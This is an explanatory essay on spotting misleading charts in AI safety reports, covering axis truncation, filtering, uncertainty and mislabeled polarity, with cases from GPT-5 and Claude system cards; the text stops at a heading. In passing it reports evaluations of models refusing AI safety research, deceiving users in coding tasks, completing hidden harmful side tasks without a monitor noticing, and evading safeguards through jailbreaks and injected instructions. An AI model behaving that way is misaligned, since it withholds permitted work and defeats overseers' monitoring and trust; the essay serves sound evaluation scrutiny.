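# Checking the charts in AI safety reports: truncated axes, filtered data and other misleading graphics in system cards and capability evaluations

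## Charts in AI safety reports and what can go wrong with them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety reports that present much of their evidence in charts. These may compare how often several models help with harmful requests, or show how quickly models' abilities have grown from one release to the next. Readers use the charts to judge whether a company had good grounds to release a model, and they usually cannot rerun the tests themselves. A chart can mislead them about the danger even when every number on it is correct.

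### What developers publish

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report tests of its capabilities, safety and behavior. Some developers call it a model card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* website lists cards for language models and image generators, with addenda for updates between major releases. Free Systems' *Model Cards* site compares what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose about their models.

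Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system cards that run to hundreds of pages. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, goes up to page 246. More than forty of those pages cover ordinary benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. The rest deal with weapons, hacking, harmful requests, and the model's honesty and welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed twelve days later and has 319 pages.

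In a risk report, a developer argues how dangerous its models are overall, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, but not always a new risk report. In the card, it explains whether the new model changes its latest risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, on eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A chart in such a document may support one claim without being relevant to the next.

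A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In AI safety reports, these evaluations focus especially on whether the model could help someone cause great harm. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 included designing RNA sequences and exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the system card in-house.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or analysis under a developer's own policy. Anthropic's policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type. OpenAI has its own scheme. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra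 reported that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking accordingly.

Test scores inform a threshold decision but do not settle it. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The evidence includes automated tests, trials of how much a model helps human participants, and probing by outside experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called the resulting judgments "a function of vibes", though he granted that most of them turn out well. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher score would have counted, and he rejected Anthropic's separate finding that the model fell short of its threshold for automating research.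 If a developer has not set a cutoff score in advance, a reader cannot simply check whether a bar crosses a line, and the chart's general appearance can have more influence on the verdict.

### One chart, several uses

Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, includes a chart of the overall level of misaligned behavior, such as deception or cooperation with a user's misuse, from the company's automated alignment assessment. The caption refers to section 6.2.3.1 of the system card for details.

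Results of this kind serve as evidence for release decisions. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave the findings of its alignment assessment as one reason for concluding that the new model did not raise the risk from misalignment. In the launch post, the same sort of chart also serves as marketing. It appears alongside a table of benchmark scores against other leading models, selected customer comments, and the price of $10 per million input tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. The launch page for the second major upgrade after Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again presents performance, price and safety together.

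A chart can also become part of a legal record. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that deploys a new model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card that contains these summaries meets the requirement. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that the company's compliance framework covers.

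These uses conflict, because a customer wants a chart that makes sense at a glance, while a safety reviewer needs the test conditions and the unflattering runs. The Fable 5 post has charts of both kinds. Under the alignment chart, Anthropic put a single line and the pointer to the card. Under a chart of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, it put a full paragraph explaining that the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real hacking, and that one of the older models in the comparison had no safeguards that block such requests. A reader who skipped that paragraph could easily overestimate the new model's improvement.

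### Graphical integrity

Darrell Huff, an American journalist, brought the problem of deceptive charts to a wide public in *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), which has sold more than 1.5 million copies in English. Huff showed how to make a small rise look steep by cutting off the bottom of the chart, so that the axis begins just below the lowest value. He also showed how pictures can exaggerate a difference. If an illustrator draws a money bag twice as tall to represent twice the income, the bag also becomes twice as wide, so it covers four times the area, and readers judge the difference by area.

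Edward Tufte, a political scientist and statistician, turned earlier warnings about misleading charts into rules for graphical integrity in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983). His central rule is that the size of a mark should be directly proportional to the number it represents, and he used a ratio called the lie factor to measure how far a chart departs from this. Tufte also asked for clear and thorough labels, and ruled out quoting data out of context. The rule about context also covers what the chartmaker left out. Modern taxonomies of chart faults developed from this early work.

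Corporate annual reports may be the closest precedent for safety reports, since in both a company presents charts about itself to people deciding whether to trust it. Accounting researchers, including Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones, have repeatedly found distorted and selective graphs in annual reports. AI companies have also published charts with errors. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with bars whose heights did not match the numbers printed on them. Anthropic corrected figures in three sections of the Fable 5 card that had named the wrong model, two days after publishing it. Such mistakes can happen without bad intent, and a reviewer can ask for a correction without first deciding whether the error was deliberate.

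Five terms make it easier to say exactly what is wrong with a chart:

- A misleader is a feature of a chart that leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the data. On an axis that starts at 80 percent, for example, the bar for a score of 84 is twice as long as the bar for 82.
- An encoding is the visual property (length, position, area, color) that stands for a number or category. In a chart of refusal rates, the length of a bar may encode the rate and its color the model.
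- A filter is any rule that removes tasks, trials, models or settings before anyone charts the results. A developer applies one when it drops every trial in which the model ran out of time.
- Polarity is whether a higher value on a chart is better or worse. A high refusal rate is good news when the requests are for help with a weapon, and bad news when they are harmless.
- A decision chart is one on which a stated safety conclusion in the report depends. An example would be a chart of hacking tests that a developer offers as proof that its safeguards are strong enough for a public release.

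The Fable 5 post contains a chart very close to that last example. Anthropic used it to show that its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block misuse, kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. The company relied partly on this result to conclude that the model was safe to release to everyone. It added in the caption that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in these tests. The chart therefore supports a claim about ordinary requests, but the claim about determined attackers needs other evidence, such as the jailbreak tests. An error in this chart would be more serious than one in the card's benchmark charts on office work, because it could undercut the case for release.

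### Drawing, data and test

Complaints about a chart in a safety report often treat three questions as one: whether the chart shows the numbers accurately, whether the numbers are complete, and whether the test measures what its makers say it measures. Each question needs different evidence.

A result from the September card helps to separate them. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign on its own. A "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

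Suppose a developer charts a result like this one. To check the drawing, a reviewer compares the length of each bar with its score and makes sure that the threshold range is at the right height on the same axis. The reviewer also checks which versions of the model appear. If the developer showed only the version with safeguards, which might refuse to take part, readers could see a low score and miss the model's underlying ability. Even a complete and accurately drawn chart would not show whether success with simulated people predicts success with real ones. To judge that, the reviewer would need to examine the design of the test.

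Outside readers can find it hard to judge whether a report is complete, even when the developer states its reporting rules. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic evaluated several snapshots (versions of the model saved at different points in training) and considered the trend across them in its final determination. Unless a section of the system card says otherwise, though, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. This default is sensible because it describes the model that customers get, but it also filters the data, so the people who made the decision may have seen evidence that readers of the card did not.

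Incomplete data and a poor test can be hard to tell apart. A developer that drops the hardest tasks from a hacking test, for example, has left out data and also made the test easier than its name suggests. Usually, though, the distinction is clear enough to divide the work. Checking a chart means checking how it is drawn and whether the numbers behind it are complete. Whether the test measures dangerous ability is a question for evaluation specialists, so a chart can pass every check and still show results from a bad test.

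Much of a catalogue of faults in news and social media charts should also apply to AI safety reports. A truncated axis exaggerates the gap between two AI models just as it exaggerates the gap between two political parties. But the catalogue was based mostly on finished images, often single charts meant for a quick look. A safety report has dozens of charts, and whether a higher value is better can change from one page to the next. The developer also sets its own thresholds and chooses which runs to chart, and a reviewer who has only the picture cannot see the runs that were left out.

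## Choosing the checks: which known chart faults matter in safety reports

### How researchers built the catalogues

Books about misleading charts long relied on examples their authors happened to notice. Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformed by Visualization*, searched more systematically. They paired ten words such as "misleading" and "dishonest" with five nouns such as "chart" and "graph", and ran the 50 phrases through three search engines and three social media sites. They also collected every thread from r/dataisugly, a Reddit forum devoted to bad charts. This gave them 129,125 images, many of them irrelevant. They reviewed the images in random order, labeled each fault, and stopped once 100 faulty charts in a row had shown no new type of fault. By then they had looked at 6,500 images and found 74 types of fault in 1,143 charts.

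They grouped the 74 types into 12 categories and arranged these along five stages: preparing the data, designing the chart, plotting it, perceiving it and interpreting it. The stages roughly indicate where a reviewer can find evidence of a fault. A truncated axis is a design fault and is visible in the chart. Selective data, the tenth most common fault in the collection, occurs during data preparation, so the chart may look perfect. The researchers excluded images that combined several charts, so the catalogue has little on faults that arise between panels, such as a scale that changes from one panel to the next.

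Lan and Liu (2024), in *I Came Across a Junk*, examined 2,227 charts from WTF Visualizations, an online gallery where anyone can submit a bad chart and say what is wrong with it. Using the submitters' tags and comments as a guide, they identified 76 flaws, 36 of which earlier catalogues had not explicitly described. The flaws fall into three categories with ten subcategories. The three categories are misinformation (charts that distort the message), uninformativeness (charts from which a reader can learn little) and unsociability (charts that make people uncomfortable, such as one that stretches a person's neck to form a bar).

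The most common flaw Lan and Liu found was a mark whose size did not match its number, which affected 730 charts, about a third of the total. Many of those charts had no axis, so the researchers could not tell whether the designer had cut off the scale, misunderstood the data or drawn carelessly.

Both catalogues concentrate on the chart itself. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) covers the whole process by which data become a public claim. The team merged the faults described in 34 earlier works, then refined the result on 700 real examples. Of these, 300 were claims that fact-checkers had rated false or only partly true, 200 were charts with accompanying text from earlier research, and 200 came from websites that dispute mainstream science on climate or vaccines. The resulting taxonomy has 24 types of problem under six headings: data, analysis, visual encoding,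 text, reasoning, and the audience's interpretation.

Only one of those six headings concerns how a chart is drawn. Among the 200 examples that paired a chart with text, the most common problem was a mismatch between the two, at 41.9 percent. Typically the text claimed more than the chart could support, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause.

### How common each fault is

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts for testing how well software can spot misleaders. Misviz draws on the two older catalogues and tracks 12 types of misleader. Misrepresentation, the paper's name for marks that do not match the values printed on them, was the most common and appeared in 32.6 percent of the charts. It was followed by 3D effects at 14.0 percent and truncated axes at 8.7 percent. Inverted axes, which run opposite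 to the direction readers expect, appeared in only 1.2 percent.

About a third of the charts in Misviz have misrepresentation, such as wrong bar heights, but that share is not a reliable estimate for system cards. Nearly all the faulty charts came from places where people post charts because something is wrong with them. Tonglet and colleagues then added 813 sound charts from a forum for good ones, and adding more would have lowered each fault's share of the collection. Among the misleading charts alone, about 47 percent have misrepresentation.

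Collections of complaints also overrepresent faults that people enjoy sharing. Lo and colleagues found 19 charts with inverted axes, and 11 of them were copies or variants of one notorious chart of gun deaths in Florida. They tagged only one chart as unfriendly to color-blind readers, though they said this fault must be far more widespread.

Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, sampled charts whether or not anyone had complained about them. They gathered Twitter posts about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021 and analyzed 9,958 that contained relevant charts. The table compares their results with those from the other two collections, as a share of all charts or posts in each.

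| Fault | Misviz | WTF Visualizations gallery | COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks out of proportion to their numbers | 32.6% | 32.8% | no figure |
| 3D effects | 14.0% | 14.9% | no separate figure |
| Truncated axis | 8.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Two vertical axes with different scales | 3.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Inverted axis | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The first two columns match closely, but this is weak confirmation because more than half of the misleading charts in Misviz came from that same gallery. The figures for truncated axes differ by a factor of seven across the three collections, and truncation was the most common fault in the collection by Lo and colleagues. To learn how often each fault occurs in safety reports, someone would have to check every chart in a set of reports chosen without knowing which had faults. Until then, the frequency figures are a poor basis for deciding which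 checks to include. A reviewer does better to ask whether a fault could occur in a safety report and how much damage it could do there.

### Sound charts and unsound conclusions

The Twitter study also casts doubt on how useful a list of visual faults can be. Lisnic and colleagues called a post misleading if its author used the chart to argue for a conclusion and made a significant reasoning error. The Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), the team's summary for general readers, reports that 84 percent of the posts that interpreted a chart were misleading by that definition. Only 11 percent of the posts with reasoning errors contained a chart that broke a common design rule, compared with 13 percent of the posts without such errors. In the whole collection, only 10 posts relied on a misreading of the chart.

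Instead, the users chose favorable data, set arbitrary thresholds or inferred causes from coincidences. One user compared American COVID-19 cases in the summer of 2020 with those in the summer of 2021, after vaccines had arrived. Cases were higher in the second summer, and the user suggested that vaccination had failed. Both curves were accurate, but the chosen dates left out the steep fall in cases in early 2021.

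A reviewer who looked only for broken design rules would have passed almost nine in ten of the misleading posts, and would have flagged the other posts about as often as the misleading ones. Arbitrary thresholds and selected time periods closely resemble choices a developer makes when it sets its own capability thresholds and picks the models for a trend chart.

The result may not fully apply to safety reports. Lisnic and colleagues judged each chart by what the poster wrote about it, so they would not have counted a chart that misled other readers without any sign of it in the post. They acknowledged that charts with design faults could still have misled people, and experiments suggest that truncated axes do. Most of the posts also reused charts made by someone else, often a government agency or a data website. An AI developer usually both draws the chart and writes the conclusion, so it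 has more opportunity to distort either one.

A checklist should therefore keep the visual checks, which are quick and need little more than the report itself, but give at least as much space to what the developer left out and what it concluded.

### Faults that carry over

Most faults of bar charts and line charts can occur in safety reports. The bars may not match their labels, as happened at the launch of GPT-5. The axis may start above zero, or its tick marks may be evenly spaced while their values rise unevenly. The title may overstate what the data show. Some of the less visual faults catalogued by Lo and colleagues also apply, namely selective data, hidden uncertainty, invalid comparison and what they call questionable prediction, which means extending a trend into the future without explaining how.

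Some of these faults need a wider search than usual, because the direction that flatters a developer can reverse. A truncated axis makes a small improvement look large, which helps a developer advertise a coding score. When the chart shows a dangerous ability, the developer benefits if a large improvement looks small, and an axis with too wide a range can have that effect. Tonglet and colleagues give the example of a global temperature chart with so broad a vertical axis that the warming almost disappears. Only 1.1 percent of the Misviz charts had an axis range that was too broad or too narrow, but in a chart of how much a model helps with weapons, a reviewer should check for too broad a range as carefully as for truncation.

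Failing to show uncertainty is another fault that matters more in safety reports than its frequency suggests. Lan and Liu recorded it in only 34 of their 2,227 charts, but people who send charts to a gallery tend to notice obviously wrong pie charts before missing error bars. When a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, the conclusion may depend on a difference of a few points on a small set of tasks. Without a measure of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether chance could have hidden a real increase in danger.

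### Faults that seldom arise

A large part of the catalogues covers charts that developers have little use for. Pie and donut charts made up a third of the gallery that Lan and Liu studied, and charts built from rows of small pictures another 13 percent. Evaluators mostly want to compare the scores of several models or follow scores over time, and bar and line charts do both better. Developers also have little use for maps, which have their own faults, such as distorted projections and large, empty regions that dominate the picture.

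The working checklist can leave these out, along with 3D effects, decorative pictures and nearly everything under unsociability. Choosing checks by frequency would have wrongly included 3D effects and misused pie charts, which rank second and fourth in Misviz. If a safety report contains a pie chart, the reviewer can still consult the full catalogue.

### What the catalogues lack

The three catalogues cover little or nothing of several choices that can change an AI test result more than any drawing error could. One is the number of attempts the model gets at each task. A "pass@5" score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five tries. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A developer could therefore truthfully draw the model's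 bar at either 20 or 67 percent.

Which of the two is more informative depends on the danger. Someone who uses a model to look for a way into a computer system can discard the failed attempts, so the higher figure better reflects the risk. If each failure wastes months of laboratory work or alerts the authorities, the chance of success on the first try matters more. The label should at least identify which figure is shown, and a comparison between models should use the same number of attempts for each.

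Testers also choose how hard to work at drawing out a model's ability, which evaluators call elicitation. They may give it better instructions, more time, or tools such as a command line. Developers often differ in such details even on ordinary benchmarks. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* examines a table in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that compares several companies' models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. From o3-mini onward, OpenAI had reported results on a subset of 477 tasks, and it averaged o3-mini's score over four trials. Google apparently used the full set for Gemini 3 and averaged over ten trials. According to the analysis, readers could fairly compare only the table's scores for two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

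Lo and colleagues would class such a table under invalid comparison. But a reader can recognize most of their examples from the picture, whereas unequal testing isn't visible in the bars. In a test of dangerous abilities, the less effort testers put into elicitation, the lower the score and the safer the model appears.

Safeguards can have the same effect. Samadi (2026), in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, warns against taking a result with safeguards on as proof that the underlying model lacks a dangerous ability. Someone who later gets around the safeguards could use any such ability. A chart of results with and without safeguards lets readers see how much of the safety depends on them.

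A chart of safeguard test results needs a note on whether the attackers adapted to the defense. Samadi discusses a Google DeepMind report on protecting Gemini models from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and attack tested, attackers who adapted to the defense did at least as well as those who did not. A chart showing only attackers who did not adapt could make the protection look better than it is.

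*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that equal gains in points on a benchmark need not represent equal gains in ability. If a benchmark happens to include many tasks of similar difficulty, a model that reaches that level will gain many points at once. A chart of the scores can then show a sudden leap where ability grew steadily, even if its axis starts at zero and has even tick marks. According to the essay, this is less of a concern for measures that correspond to something in the world, such as how much faster people work with a model's help. The catalogues treat an axis as sound if it represents the numbers faithfully, so a reviewer of trend charts also has to check whether equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability.

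Finally, some faults are hard to see without knowing the subject. Tonglet and colleagues left these out of Misviz because crowdworkers labelled many of the charts. Their example was a chart showing Democrats in red and Republicans in blue, which looks wrong only to someone who knows American politics. In a safety report, a reader who does not know the test can find it just as hard to tell whether a higher score is better or worse.

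### Two lists written for AI reports

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on AI evaluation, published a short list of common mistakes in August 2025, within days of the launches of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) names four:

- Charts do not acknowledge uncertainty, for example with error bars.
- Truncated axes make small gains look like breakthroughs.
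- Developers report selected results and leave out counterexamples or failed experiments.
- Charts lack context, such as the size of the test set or a change in method.

Only the item on truncated axes is about how a chart is drawn, which fits what Lisnic and colleagues found on Twitter. The list has no entry for misrepresentation, the most common fault in Misviz, even though the coalition opens with an example of it. In that example, a GPT-5 bar is taller than an older model's bar despite a lower score. A reviewer who used only the four items could miss this fault.

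For the item on uncertainty, a reviewer has to find out what the error bars represent as well as whether they are there. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains that bars extending one standard error each way are about half as long as bars for a 95 percent confidence interval. With the shorter bars, two models can appear clearly different even when their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

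Samadi's checklist is much longer and deals specifically with safety reports. Its seven questions cover what the developer tested, which metric it used, what it compared the result with, which threshold or decision rule applied, the state of the safeguards, the remaining uncertainty and the public claim that the table supports. Samadi expands these questions into ten steps and a worksheet. In the last step, the reader writes one sentence that the evidence can responsibly support.

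That last step is useful with summary labels. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall because of its ability to persuade people. Samadi notes that text persuasion had only marginally crossed the company's threshold, that voice had not raised the rating, and that AI-written text had outperformed professional human writing in just three of twelve cases. Writing this down gives the reader a narrower claim than "medium risk" suggests. Samadi's questions cover most of what the chart catalogues lack, including repeated attempts and special versions of a model.

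But the checklist is mainly for tables, so it doesn't include measuring a bar against its label. Samadi developed it by reading three cases closely, and the worksheet ends with an overall verdict of strong, adequate, weak or misleading. Reviewers may well disagree about that verdict. When Lisnic and colleagues had four people rate how deceptive 400 posts were, agreement between the raters was 0.243 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers are usually advised to discard ratings with an alpha below 0.667. The raters had focused on different features of the charts, and their views about the pandemic had influenced them.

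### The checks in order

Reviewers are more likely to agree on narrow questions that specific evidence can settle, such as whether a bar is twice as tall as its neighbor when its score is not twice as high. The checklist below therefore pairs each question with the evidence that would answer it. If a developer has not published that evidence, the reviewer should record the item as unsettled and name what is missing, even if the chart has no visible faults.

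The decision charts come first because few reviewers have time to check every figure in a system card. The remaining checks are roughly in order of effort. Fu and colleagues distinguish checks for agreement within a document from checks against outside evidence. A reviewer can do the first kind with the report and a ruler. There is little point in studying an axis if the bars beside it do not match their labels. To find omissions, the reviewer may need records of the test runs. Trends come last because an error in any point, axis or filter can change the slope.

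| Check | Question to ask | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision charts | Does a stated safety conclusion depend on this chart? | The passage that relies on the chart, and whether its conclusion would stand without it |
| 2. Agreement | Do the marks, printed values, caption, tables and text all give the same result? | Measured bar lengths or point positions, compared with the printed values and with the same result elsewhere in the report |
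| 3. Axes | Does the range or scale make a difference look larger or smaller than it is, and is a higher value better or worse? | The tick labels, the definition of the metric, and the same data redrawn over a suitable range |
| 4. Chart type and uncertainty | Does the chart type suit the data, and could chance account for the difference, or hide one? | What each mark counts, the number of tasks and trials, and the stated meaning of the error bars |
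| 5. Omissions | Which tasks, trials, models or settings are missing, and would they change the conclusion? | The filter rules, the number of runs before and after filtering, the attempts and tools allowed, and results with safeguards on and off |
| 6. Trends | Does the claimed change in pace survive other reasonable choices of models, dates and measures of ability? | The date and score of every model, the method of fitting the line, and the slope recalculated under those other choices |

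## Checking that bars, labels, captions and tables agree

Once a reviewer has found the decision charts, the quickest check is whether each chart is internally consistent and matches the rest of the report. Checking a simple bar chart takes a few minutes.

1. Write down the number printed on each bar, along with the model and the test.
2. Measure each bar from the baseline to the top, with a ruler on paper or in pixels on a screen.
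3. Divide the height of one bar by the height of another, then do the same with their printed numbers. If the axis starts at zero, the two ratios should match.
4. Find the same result in the report's tables and text, and compare the values.
5. Put the chart into a plain sentence, such as "the newest model lied most often", and compare it with what the developer wrote about the result.

Small mismatches mean little, because measuring and rounding both introduce error. A two-pixel error is 1 percent of a 200-pixel-tall bar but 20 percent of a 10-pixel-tall one, so tall bars give the most reliable ratios. A table value rounded to 0.17 could have been anything from 0.165 to 0.175.

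If the axis starts at b instead of zero, the height of the bar for a value v should be proportional to v − b, so when the axis starts at 80, the bar for 84 should be twice as tall as the bar for 82. If the bars fit this formula, the developer drew them correctly for the axis, and the reviewer can leave the choice of axis to the next check. Even if the chart has no visible axis, the reviewer can test the bars as long as there are three of them. For values of 50, 60 and 80 on an evenly spaced scale, the difference in height between the second and third bars should be twice the difference between the first and second, wherever the scale starts.

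In the fourth step, the reviewer must check that two figures describe the same result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives two sets of deception rates. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, the rate was 0.47 for o3, an older model, and 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a sample of conversations representing ordinary use, an automated monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. The two sets differ widely because the coding tasks were built to tempt a model into deception, so they do not contradict each other.

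Some tables can also be checked by addition. In the same card, security experts compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which, and GPT-5 won 65.1 percent of the comparisons on safety while o3 won 34.9 percent. The two shares add up to 100, as they should. The confidence intervals also agree, since subtracting the ends of GPT-5's interval (63.7 to 66.5 percent) from 100 gives the ends of o3's (33.5 to 36.3 percent).

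### The GPT-5 launch

About five minutes into its GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025, OpenAI showed a slide of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test. GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent with extended reasoning and 52.8 percent without it, against 69.1 percent for o3 and 30.8 percent for GPT-4o. FlowingData, a data visualization blog, pointed out that the bars for 69.1 and 30.8 were the same height. The bar for 52.8 was nearly twice as tall as the bar for 69.1, according to Landymore in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*.

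A second slide, half an hour into the video, covered deception. On the coding test, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0 but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* put o3's bar at roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. The same slide had results from a test in which the models answered questions about images that OpenAI had removed, and those bars were in proportion to their numbers.

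| Test | Bars compared | Ratio of printed numbers | Ratio of heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5 without extended reasoning (52.8) to o3 (69.1) | 0.76 | nearly 2 |
| Software repair | o3 (69.1) to GPT-4o (30.8) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Deception in coding | o3 (47.4) to GPT-5 (50.0) | 0.95 | about 3 |
| Deception about missing images | o3 (86.7) to GPT-5 (9) | 9.6 | in proportion |

The software repair slide drew bars of equal height for scores of 69.1 and 30.8. No choice of axis can explain that, wherever the axis starts and whether it is linear or logarithmic. The printed scores were right, but OpenAI had drawn the bars wrongly. A reader who glanced at the slide would have thought GPT-5 was far ahead of o3, when even its better score was only 5.8 points higher.

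On the deception slide, the mistake was in the label. OpenAI later published a coding deception rate of 16.5 percent for GPT-5. Dividing o3's 47.4 percent by that figure gives 2.9, which fits the bar heights in the video. The bars correctly showed that GPT-5 deceived users much less often than o3 did, but the labels made GPT-5 look slightly worse.

When a bar and its label disagree, the reviewer therefore needs a third source to tell which is right, ideally a table from the same developer. OpenAI's system card gives 0.17 and 0.47 for this test, which match the bars, so the 50.0 label was wrong. Without the card, the other pair of bars on the slide, which was drawn correctly, would have been a weaker clue that the chart's maker had plotted real data and mistyped a number. PC Gamer also considered whether OpenAI had flipped the bars because a lower deception rate is better. Flipping would not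 explain why bars labeled 50.0 and 47.4 differed threefold in height, and the other pair had not been flipped.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode "a mega chart screwup" on the day. He later blamed human error by tired staff working late on the livestream, and said that the blog post and the system card were accurate. The card's deception table supports his claim about the card. His claim about the blog post is less clear, because both Landymore and PC Gamer describe OpenAI correcting charts on its website after the launch. Neither correction was made to the video, which stayed online with the original slides.

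### A dishonesty rate that measured honesty

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains an error that measuring the chart would not reveal. Anthropic asked several models whether made-up concepts and research existed, then asked questions that assumed they did, such as how people usually apply them. It counted a model as dishonest if the model rejected the premise in the first question but answered the second as if the thing were real.

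Anthropic called the result a "dishonesty rate" in the caption. Mythos Preview, the newest model, had the highest bar, at 80.0 percent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a wiki page about the card, gives 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic described Mythos Preview just below the chart as the most consistent of the models and the most likely to push back on false premises, so either the caption or the text had to be wrong.

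A chart of hallucinations two pages later had the same problem. The test used requests that a model could not properly fulfill, because they either called for a tool it didn't have or referred to something missing, such as an attachment. Anthropic called the results hallucination rates in the caption, and Mythos Preview had 84.8 percent on the first kind of request and 93.8 percent on the second. But Anthropic wrote in the text that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both.

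The choice of prompts also shows which version to believe. Anthropic deliberately picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and warned that this raised its hallucination rate. But Opus 4.6's bar for missing tools was only 26.0 percent. If the caption were right, Opus 4.6 would have hallucinated far less than Mythos Preview on prompts chosen for its own failures. If the bars show how often a model avoided hallucinating, Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 74 percent of the prompts and Mythos Preview on about 15 percent, which fits the way the prompts were chosen.

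A reader noticed the problem in the first chart and asked Opus 4.6 to check the card's plots for others, and it flagged both charts. Anthropic revised the card on April 8, the day after publication. The changelog lists two misspelled model names, a quotation from the wrong model, a renamed index and corrections to an outside group's findings. It doesn't list either chart, and both captions are still wrong in that version.

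The clearest confirmation came in June, in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic labeled the same kinds of chart as an honesty rate and a non-hallucination rate. The text gives Mythos Preview's non-hallucination rates as 85 and 94 percent, which match the April bars. The evidence for the false-premise chart is slightly less direct, because the June text ranks the models without repeating the 80.0 percent. But the new caption defines the honesty rate as the share of premises that a model rejects both times, which fits the April description of Mythos Preview as the most consistent model.

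### Polarity has to be checked chart by chart

Errors like these are easy to make and easy to miss because whether a higher or lower score is better changes so often within a single report. On the page with the mislabeled false-premise chart, Anthropic also showed results from MASK, a test of whether pressure can make a model state something it believes to be false. It labeled those results as an honesty rate, so higher was better, but in the June card it reported MASK as a lying rate, so lower was better. If the two rates add up to 100 percent, Mythos Preview's 95.4 percent in April would become 4.6 percent in June with no change in its behavior.

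The meaning of a high score also varies among other charts in the April card. In a test of whether models would help with AI safety research, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 18 percent for Mythos Preview, "up from" 12 percent for Opus 4.6, so the newer model had done worse. In a test of whether models graded transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the best score was the one closest to zero. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, a higher score meant both a more capable model and a greater potential risk. Anthropic explained what higher or lower scores meant in the captions of these three charts, but not in the captions of the two it mislabeled.

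Whether a higher score is better or worse can even change within a figure. In June, Anthropic charted two tests of overconfidence side by side. Lower was better in the left panel, which showed how often models gave wrong answers, but higher was better in the right panel, which rated the quality of their work from 1 to 5. In OpenAI's deception table for GPT-5, lower is better in three rows and higher is better in the fourth, where GPT-5 scored 0.53 and o3 scored 0.44. OpenAI printed the direction next to each metric, which keeps readers from mistaking GPT-5's higher score in that row for a worse result.

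However, a note such as "lower is better" helps only if the metric is named correctly. If Anthropic had added that note to its dishonesty chart, the caption would have looked more complete and misled readers more. This is why the fifth step is to state the result in a plain sentence about a particular model. "Mythos Preview was dishonest in 80 percent of cases" is hard to reconcile with a paragraph that praises the model's consistency.

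### The wrong model's name

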